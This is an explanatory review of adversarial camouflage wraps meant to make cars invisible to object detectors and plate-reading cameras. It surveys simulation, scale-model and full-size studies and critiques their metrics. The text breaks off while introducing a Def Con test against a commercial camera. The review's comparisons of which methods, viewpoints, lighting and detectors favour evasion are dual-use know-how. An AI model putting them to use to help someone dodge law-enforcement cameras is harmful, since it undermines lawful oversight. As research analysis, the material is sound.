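# Adversarial vehicle wraps against object detectors and plate readers, and how long they work once detectors are retrained

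## How do cameras detect vehicles and read plates, and what is an adversarial pattern?

An adversarial vehicle wrap is a printed film for a car's body, with a pattern computed to make camera software fail to recognise the car. People still see a car, perhaps one with loud paint. The usual target is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Researchers have also printed patterns to go near number plates, designed to disrupt plate readers. These readers, also called automatic license plate recognition (ALPR) systems, find the plate in an image and turn its characters into text.

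The research grew out of work on image classifiers, models that give a whole picture a single label. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found a way to compute small changes to an image that make a model mislabel it, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). Researchers then made printed objects, including eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. A 2018 method called CAMOU applied the idea to the surface of three-dimensional car models. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) photographed a fully wrapped sedan outdoors for *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*

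Plate-reading cameras are common in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) cites crowdsourced data that had mapped over 137,000 of them by the end of August 2026. Operators can update the cameras' software, and pictures of cars it missed can be used to retrain it. How long a wrap works therefore depends on the detector as well as on its printed pattern.

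### From the camera to the database

A plate reader generally has either one high-speed camera with an infrared filter or an infrared camera beside a colour one, according to *Automated License Plate Recognition* from the International Association of Chiefs of Police. After the reader photographs a car, software has to detect the vehicle, locate the plate, read the characters, compare them with lists of wanted plates and store the record.

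Blur or darkness at capture damages every later step. The system in *Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition Using YOLOv8, SORT Tracking, and Temporal Data Interpolation* (2026) combined a detector, a tracker that follows each car from frame to frame, and character-reading software. On 3,599 frames of traffic video, its character readings had an average confidence of 0.414, which its developers attributed to motion blur. Because it used video rather than a single photograph, the system could also fill in a car's position when it missed the car between two good frames. It added 2,289 data points this way. A failure in one frame therefore need not lose the car, but filling in its position does not make a blurred plate legible.

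Some plate readers depend on vehicle detection more than others. *PatrolVision* (2025) separates direct methods, which predict the plate's position straight from the image, from indirect ones, which use prior knowledge of car bodies, such as where a plate sits relative to the rear lights. If a system searches for plates only inside vehicle boxes, it never reads the plate of a car it fails to detect, so it has nothing to compare with a list. A direct method can still read that plate, so a wrap that defeats a vehicle detector may have no effect on a plate reader.

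If the detector misses a plate, the character reader has nothing to read, and a badly placed box around the plate can cut off characters or include clutter. *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems*, a fact sheet from the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, describes systems that capture a passing vehicle if the algorithm detects something it classifies as a plate. Such a system may have no picture of a vehicle whose plate it doesn't detect.

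Older character readers cut the plate image into separate characters and recognise each one. Newer ones read the plate without separating the characters, and *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) describes networks that also correct their own output by learning how plates are formatted. An error at this stage records the car under the wrong number. A later search for the true plate then misses the car, and the wrong number may match somebody else's entry on a police list. In 2009, San Francisco police handcuffed a woman at gunpoint after a plate reader's error had marked her car as stolen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes this and several similar stops in its guide *Automated License Plate Readers*.

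The stored record usually holds more than the plate number. EFF lists photographs, colour, make and model, damage and bumper stickers. Police can search by a vehicle's features without entering a plate. Agencies keep the data for anything from three minutes to several years.

An adversarial pattern causes one program to misinterpret an image without removing the information in it. For instance, in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a printed rim that covers no part of the plate, so anyone who opens the picture can read the number. The operator can also run stored footage through a different detector later. A cover over the plate, by contrast, keeps the characters out of the image, and neither a person nor a better program can recover them. An adversarial pattern may still prevent the automatic alert or searchable entry that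 would have led somebody to look, and with this many cameras, people view few pictures without one.

### How pixels become boxes and scores

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. Layers of filters, with values learned from labelled images, convert those numbers into maps of where certain features occur. Early layers pick out edges and bits of texture, and later layers pick out larger parts such as wheels. The last layers turn the maps into predictions. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of real-time detectors, processes the whole image in a single pass. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes the basic scheme, in which the software divides the image into cells and predicts boxes for each cell. Each predicted box has a position, a width, a height, a confidence score, and a probability for each class.

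Several cells usually respond to the same car, so the raw output contains duplicate boxes. A filtering step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it heavily. Two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN work differently, first proposing regions that may hold an object and then classifying them. Query-based models predict the final set of boxes directly and need no filtering (*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, 2025). According to Sapkota and Karkee's *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), the small models in YOLO27, released in 2026, keep the dense predictions of earlier versions, while the larger ones use queries.

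The system discards any detection whose score is below a confidence threshold, so a pattern can lower the score without preventing detection. Di and colleagues set their threshold at 0.25. In one of their comparisons, the wrap lowered a detector's score for the car from 0.90 to 0.74, and the car still counted as detected.

Overlapping predictions also make the attacker's task harder. NIST notes that evading a detector is harder than fooling a classifier because the attack has to succeed in multiple boxes at different scales. One correctly labeled box above the confidence threshold is enough to detect the vehicle.

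### Miss rate, precision and AP50

To measure failure, evaluators compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn. Under the AP50 convention a predicted box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A correct box is a true positive, a box with no matching car is a false positive, and a car with no matching box is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

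miss rate = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

The miss rate is the share of cars in view that the detector fails to report, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct.

Precision and recall both change with the score threshold, so average precision (AP) combines them without fixing a threshold. To compute it, evaluators rank all the boxes by score, calculate precision and recall after each box in turn, and take the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

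In an invented example, a detector processes 100 photographs, each showing one plain car, and discards any box that scores below 0.25. It draws correct boxes around 98 of the cars. Of these boxes, 78 score above 0.50, 12 score between 0.32 and 0.38, and 8 score between 0.16 and 0.20, so the detector keeps 90 and discards 8. The other two cars get no box. The detector also draws five false boxes, around bins and shadows, with scores between 0.26 and 0.30. Every car is then given a pattern that lowers the score of each correct box by 0.15 and changes nothing else.

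| | Plain cars | Patterned cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found | 90 | 78 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 22% |
| Precision | 90/95 = 94.7% | 78/83 = 94.0% |
| AP50 | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The miss rate more than doubles while AP50 barely changes. For the plain cars, the first 90 boxes in the ranking are all correct, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90. The next eight correct boxes come after the five false ones, at a precision of about 0.95 (98 correct out of 103), so AP50 is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.95, or roughly 0.976. For the patterned cars, the same calculation gives 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.95, or 0.970. The drop is small because the twelve cars that fell below the threshold still rank behind only five false boxes.

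A study that reports only AP50 can therefore understate how many cars a system with a fixed threshold would miss. A miss rate, however, depends on the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the detector in the example would find 90 of the patterned cars, but in a real scene it would also produce more false boxes.

AP figures from general benchmarks are calculated differently. On COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs, researchers average AP over overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 and over many classes of object. Sapkota and Karkee report scores from 42.3 to 60.4 for YOLO27 models on this measure, which are not comparable with an AP50 for pictures of a single car.

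### Why a decorative pattern can lower a score

People recognise a car under almost any paint. A detector learns whichever features of its training images help predict the label, and ordinary training does not restrict it to the cues people use. NIST suggests that adversarial examples may arise because models rely on features that do not match human perception.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard neural network relied more on local shape than on texture. For some years the best-known view had been that networks go by texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, and found that networks favoured the surface where people favoured the shape. The 2025 study instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. The network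 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but 28% when the picture was cut into a six-by-six grid and the tiles were shuffled, which breaks up local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and a modern training recipe raised the network's figure to 62%.

The older networks relied on small fragments of shape much more than people do, and on texture less than many researchers had assumed. A bold print plausibly interferes with both, because it adds false edges as well as a false surface. This is an inference, since Burgert and colleagues tested classifiers and their results apply to vehicle detectors only by analogy. They also found that models trained on overhead imagery relied on texture more than models trained on ordinary photographs.

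Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offer one explanation for why a computed pattern should do more than any other busy paint job, which is that a network behaves partly like a very long weighted sum. Many small changes to the input, each harmless alone, can add up if they all push the score the same way. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) give a toy example in which shifting every input value by 0.5 raises the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. They add that researchers have reached no consensus on the cause. They also list training data that lacks some of the features a model will encounter as a possible cause. To the extent that this is right, new training images should help.

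The changes made to a vehicle cannot be faint. Detectors generally withstand tiny pixel-level changes better than classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that a physical pattern also loses detail when it is printed and again when a camera photographs it. Researchers therefore accept visible patterns if they do not look suspicious. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto (2023) compared a computed car pattern with real graffiti on a car.

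A pattern computed for one photograph may fail when the car turns or the light changes, so researchers look for a pattern that works on average across many angles, distances and lighting conditions. This method is called expectation over transformation. Because the resulting pattern is a compromise between views, it can work well on average and still have no effect from a particular viewpoint.

### Patches, full coverage and the attacker's knowledge

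An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to a small region, such as a sticker on a door. Full-coverage camouflage covers most of the painted surface, as a wrap would. A patch stops working when something hides it or the camera is on the other side of the car. Full coverage shows some of the pattern from every side, but it costs much more in film and labour. It also leaves the windows, wheels and headlights bare, and Di and colleagues found that these parts could still help a detector recognise a vehicle.

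Test results also depend on what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the target model. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and justifies it as a way to test against the worst case. Developers also use white-box attacks in adversarial training, recomputing them against a model as it learns. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguish attackers who can query the model and get scores, attackers who get only its final decisions, and attackers who make the pattern on another model and transfer it to the target. A driver passing a roadside camera normally receives neither scores nor decisions, so transfer usually matters most outside the laboratory. Transfer here means a pattern's effect on a detector, vehicle or camera it was not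 made for.

An attacker may want to hide the car, so that no box above the threshold remains, or to have it misclassified, either as something chosen in advance (a targeted attack) or as anything else (an untargeted one). Di and colleagues saw both outcomes with their wrap. In some pictures the detector reported nothing, and in others it labelled the car a "vase" or a "suitcase". Both are misses for a system that records only cars, but the "suitcase" box still marks an object in the road, which a tracker or a human reviewer could pick up. The label "truck" may make the attack fail, because a plate reader that accepts any kind of vehicle will still look for the plate. Miss rates from two studies are comparable only if both count such wrong labels in the same way.

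## What have vehicle camouflage studies shown in simulation and on scale models?

Researchers have tested most vehicle camouflage on simulated cars, and some of it on printed scale models, because a full-size wrap is expensive and a fair test needs pictures from many angles. Detectors usually reach an average AP50 of about 60% to 90% on the plain car. The strongest patterns have lowered it to under 10% in simulation and to between 20% and 45% on printed models. The scores depend on the test images, the detectors and the plain-car baselines, all of which have varied a lot.

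### From flat patches to whole cars

Flat patches work from one side only, so researchers began to pattern the surface of the whole car, starting with *CAMOU* (2018). To improve a pattern step by step, researchers need to know how a small change of paint at one spot would change the detector's score. Software can trace the detector's calculations back from the score to the image's pixels, but an ordinary simulator offers no way to trace those pixels back to the paint. *CAMOU* therefore trained a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together, and searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. It reported that the pattern hid vehicles in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

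In 2020 Tong Wu and colleagues avoided the same obstacle in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that has since become the usual test bed. They used a genetic algorithm, which tries many patterns, keeps the best and recombines them. They then repeated the winning pattern over the whole car.

Differentiable renderers, which draw a 3D car and record how each pixel depends on the paint, made both workarounds unnecessary. But they had their own faults, which *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes. The renderer behind FCA, a full-coverage method from 2022, lit the car with its own light source, so the car did not match the light and shadow of the street. DTA, from the same year, could reproduce shadows, but it repeated one square pattern over the bodywork, and the pattern fell on the car differently in the final test than it had while the software was computing it. On the detector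 YOLOv3, the plain simulated car had an AP50 of 70.0%, which fell to 62.3% with a random pattern, 55.5% with FCA and 50.7% with DTA.

RAUCA's renderer mapped the pattern onto the car exactly, as FCA had, and added a network that copies the scene's light and fog onto the paint. RAUCA also used pictures in 16 kinds of weather, and its pattern reduced AP50 to 30.4%. The weather pictures helped only with the new renderer, where they lowered AP50 from 42% to 30%. With an older renderer they weakened the attack, raising AP50 from 60% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues think the older renderer could not put the weather on the car itself, so extra weather only made the car look more out of place against its background.

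The same team's extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), computed the printable pattern directly. Earlier software had improved an intermediate form of the pattern, which was weakened when it was converted for printing.

### Patterns that look less strange

None of these patterns looked like ordinary paint. In *CNCA*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to make a more natural-looking pattern with a diffusion model, which generates images from written prompts. They asked 45 people to rate how natural each car looked, from 1 to 5. A normal car averaged 4.68, the new pattern 2.84, and four older patterns between 1.84 and 2.11.

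CNCA was at least as effective as the older patterns it was tested against. Averaged over six simulated tests with different detectors, it lowered AP50 to 49.5%, compared with 50.4% for the best of the older patterns. Those patterns did not include RAUCA, which had lowered YOLOv3's AP50 to 30.4% in a very similar test by the same group, while CNCA lowered it only to 48.5%.

Lyu and colleagues also made several versions of one design, with different limits on how far it could stray from a natural image. In a separate survey, the most natural version scored 4.79, but it lowered AP50 only to 60.6%, from 71.2% for the plain car. The strongest version scored 3.54 and lowered AP50 to 44.9%. The version with no limit looked stranger, scoring 1.71, but was less effective than the strongest version, with AP50 at 52.0%.

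### Cars rebuilt from photographs

All the methods up to 2024 needed a ready-made 3D model of the car, and most also needed a simulated street to put it in. Newer work has begun to replace both with reconstructions from photographs. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGA, the first method to do this with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as a very large number of soft coloured blobs, and software adjusts their position, size and colour until the rendered scene matches the photographs.

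In the standard version, a blob can change colour with the direction of view. This helps reproduce reflections, but it is a fault for camouflage because the computation can give the car one pattern from the left and another from the front, which nobody can print. PGA allowed only colour changes that are the same from every side. Its successor, *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), separated the colour of the surface from the light falling on it, so the software could show the same paint at noon and at dusk.

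Both methods also address a conflict between views: a change of paint that hides the car from the front may make it easier to detect from the side. *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) identifies these conflicts and changes the weight given to each angle. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents another multi-view method, tested on cars, tanks and pedestrians. R-PGA gives extra weight to the views and lighting where the pattern keeps failing, rather than aiming only for a good average.

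*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes software that repaints vehicles in real photographs, without using a 3D car model. The new paint either matches the vehicle's immediate surroundings or resembles something common in that kind of scene. On photographs from COCO, this lowered the AP50 of Faster R-CNN from 85.6% to 15.8%, while two patch methods lowered it only to 73.8% and 75.4%.

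These edits are less like a wrap than one might think from the figures, because each photograph gets its own edit and there is no single pattern to print. The developers acknowledge that they do not model the vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint. Some of the COCO "vehicles" are boats and aeroplanes. For a physical test, the team projected edited pictures onto 3D-printed models and photographed them, and the detector's confidence dropped clearly. People preferred the edits to those of two rival methods, in 53.1% of cases for the first approach and 85.3% for the second. But they were asked which edit best matched a reference area, and a car that closely matches a patch of grass can still attract attention on a road.

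### What a practical pattern loses

Most of these studies assumed that the pattern could be made. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) also considered cost, installation and driving. They note that full-colour vinyl wraps start at around $2,000 and need trained installers. They computed patterns under various limits, such as a coarser design, a small set of colours or uncovered windows, and tested them on synthetic aerial images, but did not print any.

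They measured an "effective attack success rate". To calculate it, they counted the cars that the detector found without the pattern but missed with it, subtracted those it missed without the pattern but found with it, and divided the result by the number it found without the pattern. If a detector finds 100 plain cars, then misses 40 of them with the pattern but finds 5 new ones, the rate is 35%.

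With no limits, the rate was 95.8% in the renderer the team used to compute the patterns. A coarser design lowered it only slightly, to 94.8%. Leaving parts such as the windows bare lowered it to 75.8%, and applying all the limits together, with the colours fixed in advance, lowered it to 12.7%.

The team then repeated the test in Blender, a 3D program with more realistic lighting. The unlimited pattern fell to 70.0% there, but the most practical one rose to 44.6%. Part of that rise had little to do with how the pattern was computed. A random pattern, equally coarse and with a similarly small set of colours, rose from 3.2% in the first renderer to 20.2% in Blender, so almost any busy pattern had some effect on the Blender images. The patterns ranked only roughly the same in the two renderers, and neither test used images from a real aerial camera.

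Changing the shape of the bodywork as well brought the rate in the first renderer back to between 87% and 89%. This is hard to do on a car that has to be built and driven.

### The results side by side

The table gives AP50 for the plain car and then for the patterned one, except in the last row. "White-box" marks the detector used to compute the pattern. The FCA and DTA scores come from Zhou and colleagues' re-tests, so that they share a baseline with RAUCA.

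| Study | Question | Test images and vehicle | Detectors | Printed? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA (2022), re-tested by Zhou and colleagues | Does covering the whole surface help? | CARLA, Audi E-Tron | YOLOv3 and five others | 1:12 model | YOLOv3: simulation 70.0% → 55.5%; model 77.0% → 49.3% |
| DTA (2022), re-tested by Zhou and colleagues | Do realistic shadows help? | CARLA, Audi E-Tron | YOLOv3 and five others | 1:12 model | YOLOv3: simulation 70.0% → 50.7%; model 77.0% → 33.9% |
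| RAUCA (2024), Zhou and colleagues | Does modelling light and weather help? | CARLA, Audi E-Tron | YOLOv3 (white-box) and five others | 1:12 model | YOLOv3: simulation 70.0% → 30.4%; model 77.0% → 19.5% |
| RAUCA, extended (2024), Zhou and colleagues | Does computing the printable pattern directly help? | CARLA in new weather, Audi E-Tron | YOLOv3 (white-box) and five others | 1:12 model | Mean of six: simulation 72.9% → 8.4%; model 92.4% → 44.8% |
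| CNCA (2024), Lyu and colleagues | Can the pattern look more natural? | CARLA, Audi E-Tron | YOLOv3 (white-box) and five others; five in the printed test | 1:12 model | Mean of six: simulation 77.9% → 49.5%. YOLOv3: model 70.5% → 36.3% |
| PGA (2025), Lou and colleagues | Can photographs replace the ready-made 3D car? | CARLA car; Audi Q5 model; VW Golf Sportsvan | Faster R-CNN (white-box) and three others | 1:24 model and one full-size car | Mean of four: simulation 85.6% → 22.9%; model at 50 cm 87.9% → 28.7%. Faster R-CNN: full-size car 88.5% → 25.7% |
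| R-PGA (2026), Lou and colleagues | Can a pattern hold up in its worst views and light? | CARLA car; Audi Q5 model | YOLOv3 (white-box) and five others | 1:24 model | Mean of six: simulation 63.0% → 6.8%. YOLOv3: model 91.3% → 28.4% |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) | Can edits to real photographs hide a vehicle and suit the scene? | 400 COCO and 728 aerial photographs, many vehicles | Faster R-CNN and ViTDet (both white-box), with others as black boxes | No; projected onto 3D-printed models | Faster R-CNN: COCO 85.6% → 15.8%; aerial 98.3% → 22.9% |
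| Overhead study (2024), Yeghiazaryan and colleagues | What does a practical pattern lose? | Synthetic aerial images, many car shapes | RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 (all white-box) | No | Success rate, no limits and then strictest limits: first renderer 95.8% and 12.7%; Blender 70.0% and 44.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the studies, because cars without camouflage get different scores even in studies that use the same simulator and detector.

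### From the simulator to the model car

The two RAUCA studies found opposite results when they compared simulation with scale models. In the first, the printed pattern worked better on the model car than in the CARLA simulator, as did nearly all its rivals. Zhou and colleagues suspected that they had photographed the models from viewpoints that happened to favour the attack. In the second, the pattern cut the average score of six detectors to 8.4% in simulation, but only to 44.8% on the model. R-PGA reports a similar gap for YOLOv3, which scored 2.3% in simulation and 28.4% on the toy car. Simulated scores are therefore a poor guide to physical results, and the recent studies suggest that they usually overstate how well a pattern works.

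Lighting accounts for some of the gap. Lou and colleagues photographed the toy car under strong, normal and low light. With R-PGA's pattern, AP50 was 18.5% in normal light and 36.4% in low light. With the pattern from GCAC, a 2025 method they tested for comparison, AP50 rose from 23.5% to 81.5%, so GCAC lost most of its effect in low light.

Scale models reproduce some conditions well, such as apparent size. A 1:24 car photographed from 50 cm takes up about as much of the picture as a real car at 12 metres. But the model is stationary and clean, and it reflects a room rather than the sky. Its pattern is printed on a few small stickers, while a real wrap uses metres of film stretched over curved panels. None of these studies measured how much these differences affect the results.

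PGA's test on the Golf avoids the problem of scale because it used a full-size car. The team photographed the car from a drone, computed a pattern from the reconstruction and applied it as stickers. AP50 fell from 88.5% to 25.7%, close to the toy-car result. However, the test covered only one car, and scores are reported only for the detector that the pattern was designed to fool. Di and colleagues' wrapped Peugeot is a more demanding full-size test.

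### Baselines, camera angles and thresholds

FCA's scores depend heavily on the test images. On YOLOv3, in simulated weather not used to create RAUCA's pattern, FCA lowered AP50 from 81.4% to 63.4% in the first RAUCA study and from 59.1% to 35.7% in the second. In R-PGA's simulated test, the fall was only from 52.5% to 49.8%. All three tests used the CARLA simulator. A study's choice of viewpoints, weather and surface material can therefore make an older method look respectable or nearly useless, even without any intention to mislead.

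Camera height is one reason the baselines differ. In the PGA study, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 91.3% for the plain car when the camera looked down at 20 degrees, and 65.5% at 60 degrees. The pattern reduced these scores to 21.0% and zero. It was least effective at 20 degrees, probably the closest of these angles to a roadside camera's view, and most effective where the detector was already weakest. Lou and colleagues left steeper angles out of that study because detectors do badly there anyway, but included them in the R-PGA study, up to a camera directly overhead. This helps explain the low baseline of 63.0% for the plain car and the very low score of 6.8% with camouflage.

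The R-PGA paper gives the average for plain cars as 61.3%, but its six figures average 63.0%. Two of its results tables also disagree about which older methods some scores belong to. In the toy-car test, the paper names a rival at 34.5% as the best competitor, although it lists ACTIVE, from 2023, at 32.8%. These errors don't change the large difference between plain and patterned cars, but they do reduce R-PGA's lead on a printed model from the reported six percentage points to about four over ACTIVE.

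Comparing a computed pattern only with a plain car can also overstate the benefit of computing it, because any loud paint job can reduce a detector's accuracy somewhat. In the extended RAUCA study, a random pattern lowered the average across six detectors from 72.9% to 59.1%, about a fifth of the drop from the computed pattern. The main comparisons in the PGA and R-PGA studies include no random pattern, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from the computation and how much from unusual paint.

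Most of these studies report AP50 and no miss rate, so they may understate how many cars a system would miss. The overhead study reports both success rate and average precision. Its unlimited pattern had a success rate of 95.8% in the first renderer, while average precision fell by 51 percentage points. But the success rate, like a miss rate, depends on the confidence threshold. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues set thresholds between 48% and 87%, far above the 25% that Di and colleagues used. With a threshold of 87%, a car whose score drops from 90% to 80% counts as missed.

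### Public detectors without defences

The detectors in the table are public models, and several are old. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, yet R-PGA's developers still used it to compute their pattern in 2026. In the overhead study, the attacked detectors were trained only on synthetic images. Their average precision on real aerial photographs was only 49% to 64%, compared with 80% to 96% for the same designs trained on real photographs. A weak detector's confidence is easier to push below the detection threshold, so the attack success rates probably overstate how well the patterns would work against a well-trained detector.

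Lou and colleagues also ran R-PGA's pattern against two larger models trained on broader data, GLIP and DINO. AP50 for the simulated car fell from 93.9% to 67.5% on GLIP and from 89.9% to 74.2% on DINO. The same pattern had reduced AP50 to 2.3% on YOLOv3.

None of the main results comes from a detector trained on camouflaged cars. Zhou and colleagues recommend adversarial training with their own camouflage as a remedy, and Zhang and colleagues report that training on PhyCamo's patterns can make detectors more robust.

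## Do the patterns work on full-size cars?

Two tests reported in 2026 each used a real car with a full wrap. In the first, six public detectors each found a wrapped Peugeot in photographs at least 83% of the time. In the second, a commercial plate-reading camera detected a Toyota with its body wrapped, and stopped responding only after the testers covered the windows too. Early news reports described the Toyota test as a success.

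### The wrapped Peugeot

Di and colleagues covered a Peugeot 307 sedan in matte printed film. They parked it outdoors facing north, east, south and west, photographed it from all sides at two distances, and took more pictures from a roof about two storeys up. Including photographs of the plain car, there were 394 images. The detectors were all trained on COCO, and none were retrained on camouflaged cars.

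Wei Cai, one of the team, had helped compute the pattern in earlier work for a different car and against YOLOv3, which was not among the six detectors in this test. The Peugeot results therefore show how well the pattern works on a car and detectors it was not designed for.

| Detector | AP50, plain → wrapped | Miss rate, plain → wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80% → 94.06% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
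| YOLOv8 | 98.67% → 95.93% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 99.04% → 97.21% | 4.39% → 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 99.50% → 98.43% | 0.00% → 2.50% |
| SSD | 99.50% → 98.50% | 14.10% → 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40% → 92.00% | 13.60% → 10.40% |

The miss rate rose most for YOLOv5 and less for each later YOLO version. Di and colleagues conclude that the newer versions are more robust. But YOLOv5 is also the closest of the three to YOLOv3 in age and design, which may be why the pattern worked best against it.

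SSD and Faster R-CNN, two older designs, missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one. The wrap is unlikely to have made the car easier to recognise. The team photographed the plain and wrapped cars about a week apart, because the film had to be printed and fitted in between, and they could not reproduce the light or the camera positions exactly. They list this as one possible reason for the result, along with the two detectors' different designs and high miss rates on the plain car.

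Chance could also explain the smaller changes. Di and colleagues don't say how many of the 394 images show the wrapped car. If about half do, each photograph accounts for roughly half a percentage point. Faster R-CNN's fall and YOLO11's rise then each come to about six photographs, and RT-DETR's rise comes to five. Neighbouring shots of a parked car also look much alike, so one awkward viewpoint can produce several misses. YOLOv5's rise, at around 26 photographs, is much harder to explain by chance.

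The wrap hardly changed AP50, even for YOLOv5, whose miss rate more than quadrupled. SSD missed the plain car in 14.1% of cases but still had an AP50 of 99.5%, which is possible because AP50 also counts correct boxes below the confidence threshold. When AP was also averaged over stricter overlaps, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR did slightly better on the wrapped car, with RT-DETR rising from 88.30% to 90.72%. Differences of two or three points in this data set probably mean very little.

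Di and colleagues did not wrap the car in a random design for comparison, so some of YOLOv5's extra misses might have happened with any loud pattern.

The stickers on the full-size Golf in the PGA study took more than 60 points off Faster R-CNN's AP50, compared with 5.4 for the wrap on the Peugeot. But Lou and colleagues had made the Golf's pattern for that car and detector. The Peugeot result therefore doesn't show the most a wrap can do, but it is the better guide to what a driver could expect from a ready-made pattern.

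### From the simulated car to the Peugeot

Di and colleagues also give results for three of the detectors on simulated images and on a scale model. The table shows the miss rate for the plain car first, then for the camouflaged car.

| | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78% → 59.50% | 29.20% → 63.20% | 13.09% → 63.27% |
| Scale model | 31.56% → 19.84% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 32.78% → 62.78% |
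| Peugeot | 3.87% → 17.00% | 4.66% → 10.50% | 0.00% → 2.50% |

The pattern added about 31 percentage points to YOLOv5's miss rate in simulation and 13 on the real car, which Di and colleagues describe as a loss of roughly 60% of the effect. The same calculation gives a loss of 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR, so the pattern kept the largest share of its effect against YOLOv5.

Part of the gap comes from the pictures. YOLOv5 missed the plain car in more than a quarter of the simulated images but in fewer than one in 25 of the real photographs, so more of the simulated cars were probably already close to the threshold. One way to allow for this is to divide the rise by the share of plain cars that the detector found, much as Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did for their success rate. That gives 43% in simulation (30.72 out of 71.22) and 14% on the Peugeot (13.13 out of 96.13), so the camouflage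 still lost about two-thirds of its effect.

One scale-model result makes little sense. YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged model less often than the plain one, yet its precision fell from 97.40% to 45.13%, meaning more than half of its detections were wrong. Di and colleagues describe the scale-model results as intermediate between simulation and the real car, but that description does not fit this result, and they do not explain it. The table may contain an error.

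RT-DETR's scale-model result is more worrying for the rest of the field, because most camouflage studies stop at scale models. RT-DETR missed the camouflaged scale model 62.78% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated car, but missed the real car only 2.50% of the time. Researchers who tested only the scale model would have concluded that printing the pattern barely weakened the attack.

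Di and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap. They stretched and cropped the pattern to fit another car, and enlarging it from the size of a 1:24 model blurred the detail. Ink, reflections and changing daylight altered what the camera recorded. They also think that training on a dataset as large and varied as COCO may make a detector robust. But COCO-trained detectors missed the simulated car about 60% of the time. Their training can therefore explain the gap only if they handle real photographs, which they were trained on, better than computer graphics. The team did not test the causes separately, and nobody yet knows how much of the gap a better-fitted wrap would close.

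### Evening light and the view from above

The team took another 200 pictures of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, compared with 17.0% by day. Faster R-CNN missed it in 0.5%, and SSD never missed it. Di and colleagues infer that the camera loses the pattern's fine detail in poor light, so the detectors rely on coarser features that the pattern does not affect.

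That is plausible, and GCAC's pattern also lost most of its effect in low light when Lou and colleagues tried it on a toy car. But the Peugeot photographs are weak evidence for it because there are no evening results for the plain car. SSD missed the plain car in 14.1% of the daytime pictures, so its perfect evening score suggests that the evening pictures were easier for some other reason, perhaps the distances or angles.

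The wrap seemed to work much better from above. Di and colleagues took 26 pictures of the car with a small drone. In the results they show, YOLOv5 labeled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN labeled it a bottle, and YOLOv9 and DETR, which were not in the main test, labeled it a mobile phone. A drone's camera captures mostly the roof, which the film covers completely, and little of the wheels or grille.

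The team calls this a fundamental vulnerability, but 26 pictures are little evidence for such a broad claim. They report no miss rate for the pictures or for the plain car from the same height. Public detectors often do badly from steep angles, so some of the strange labels might have appeared without the wrap. The finding is more relevant to drones than to plate readers, which need a view of the plate.

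### The Toyota at Def Con

All of these were public detectors running on stored photographs. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, founder of the cybersecurity company SIXCYBER, tried a wrap on a commercial system from Flock, which sells plate-reading cameras to police departments across the United States. With help from the car YouTube channel Donut Media, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his computed patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

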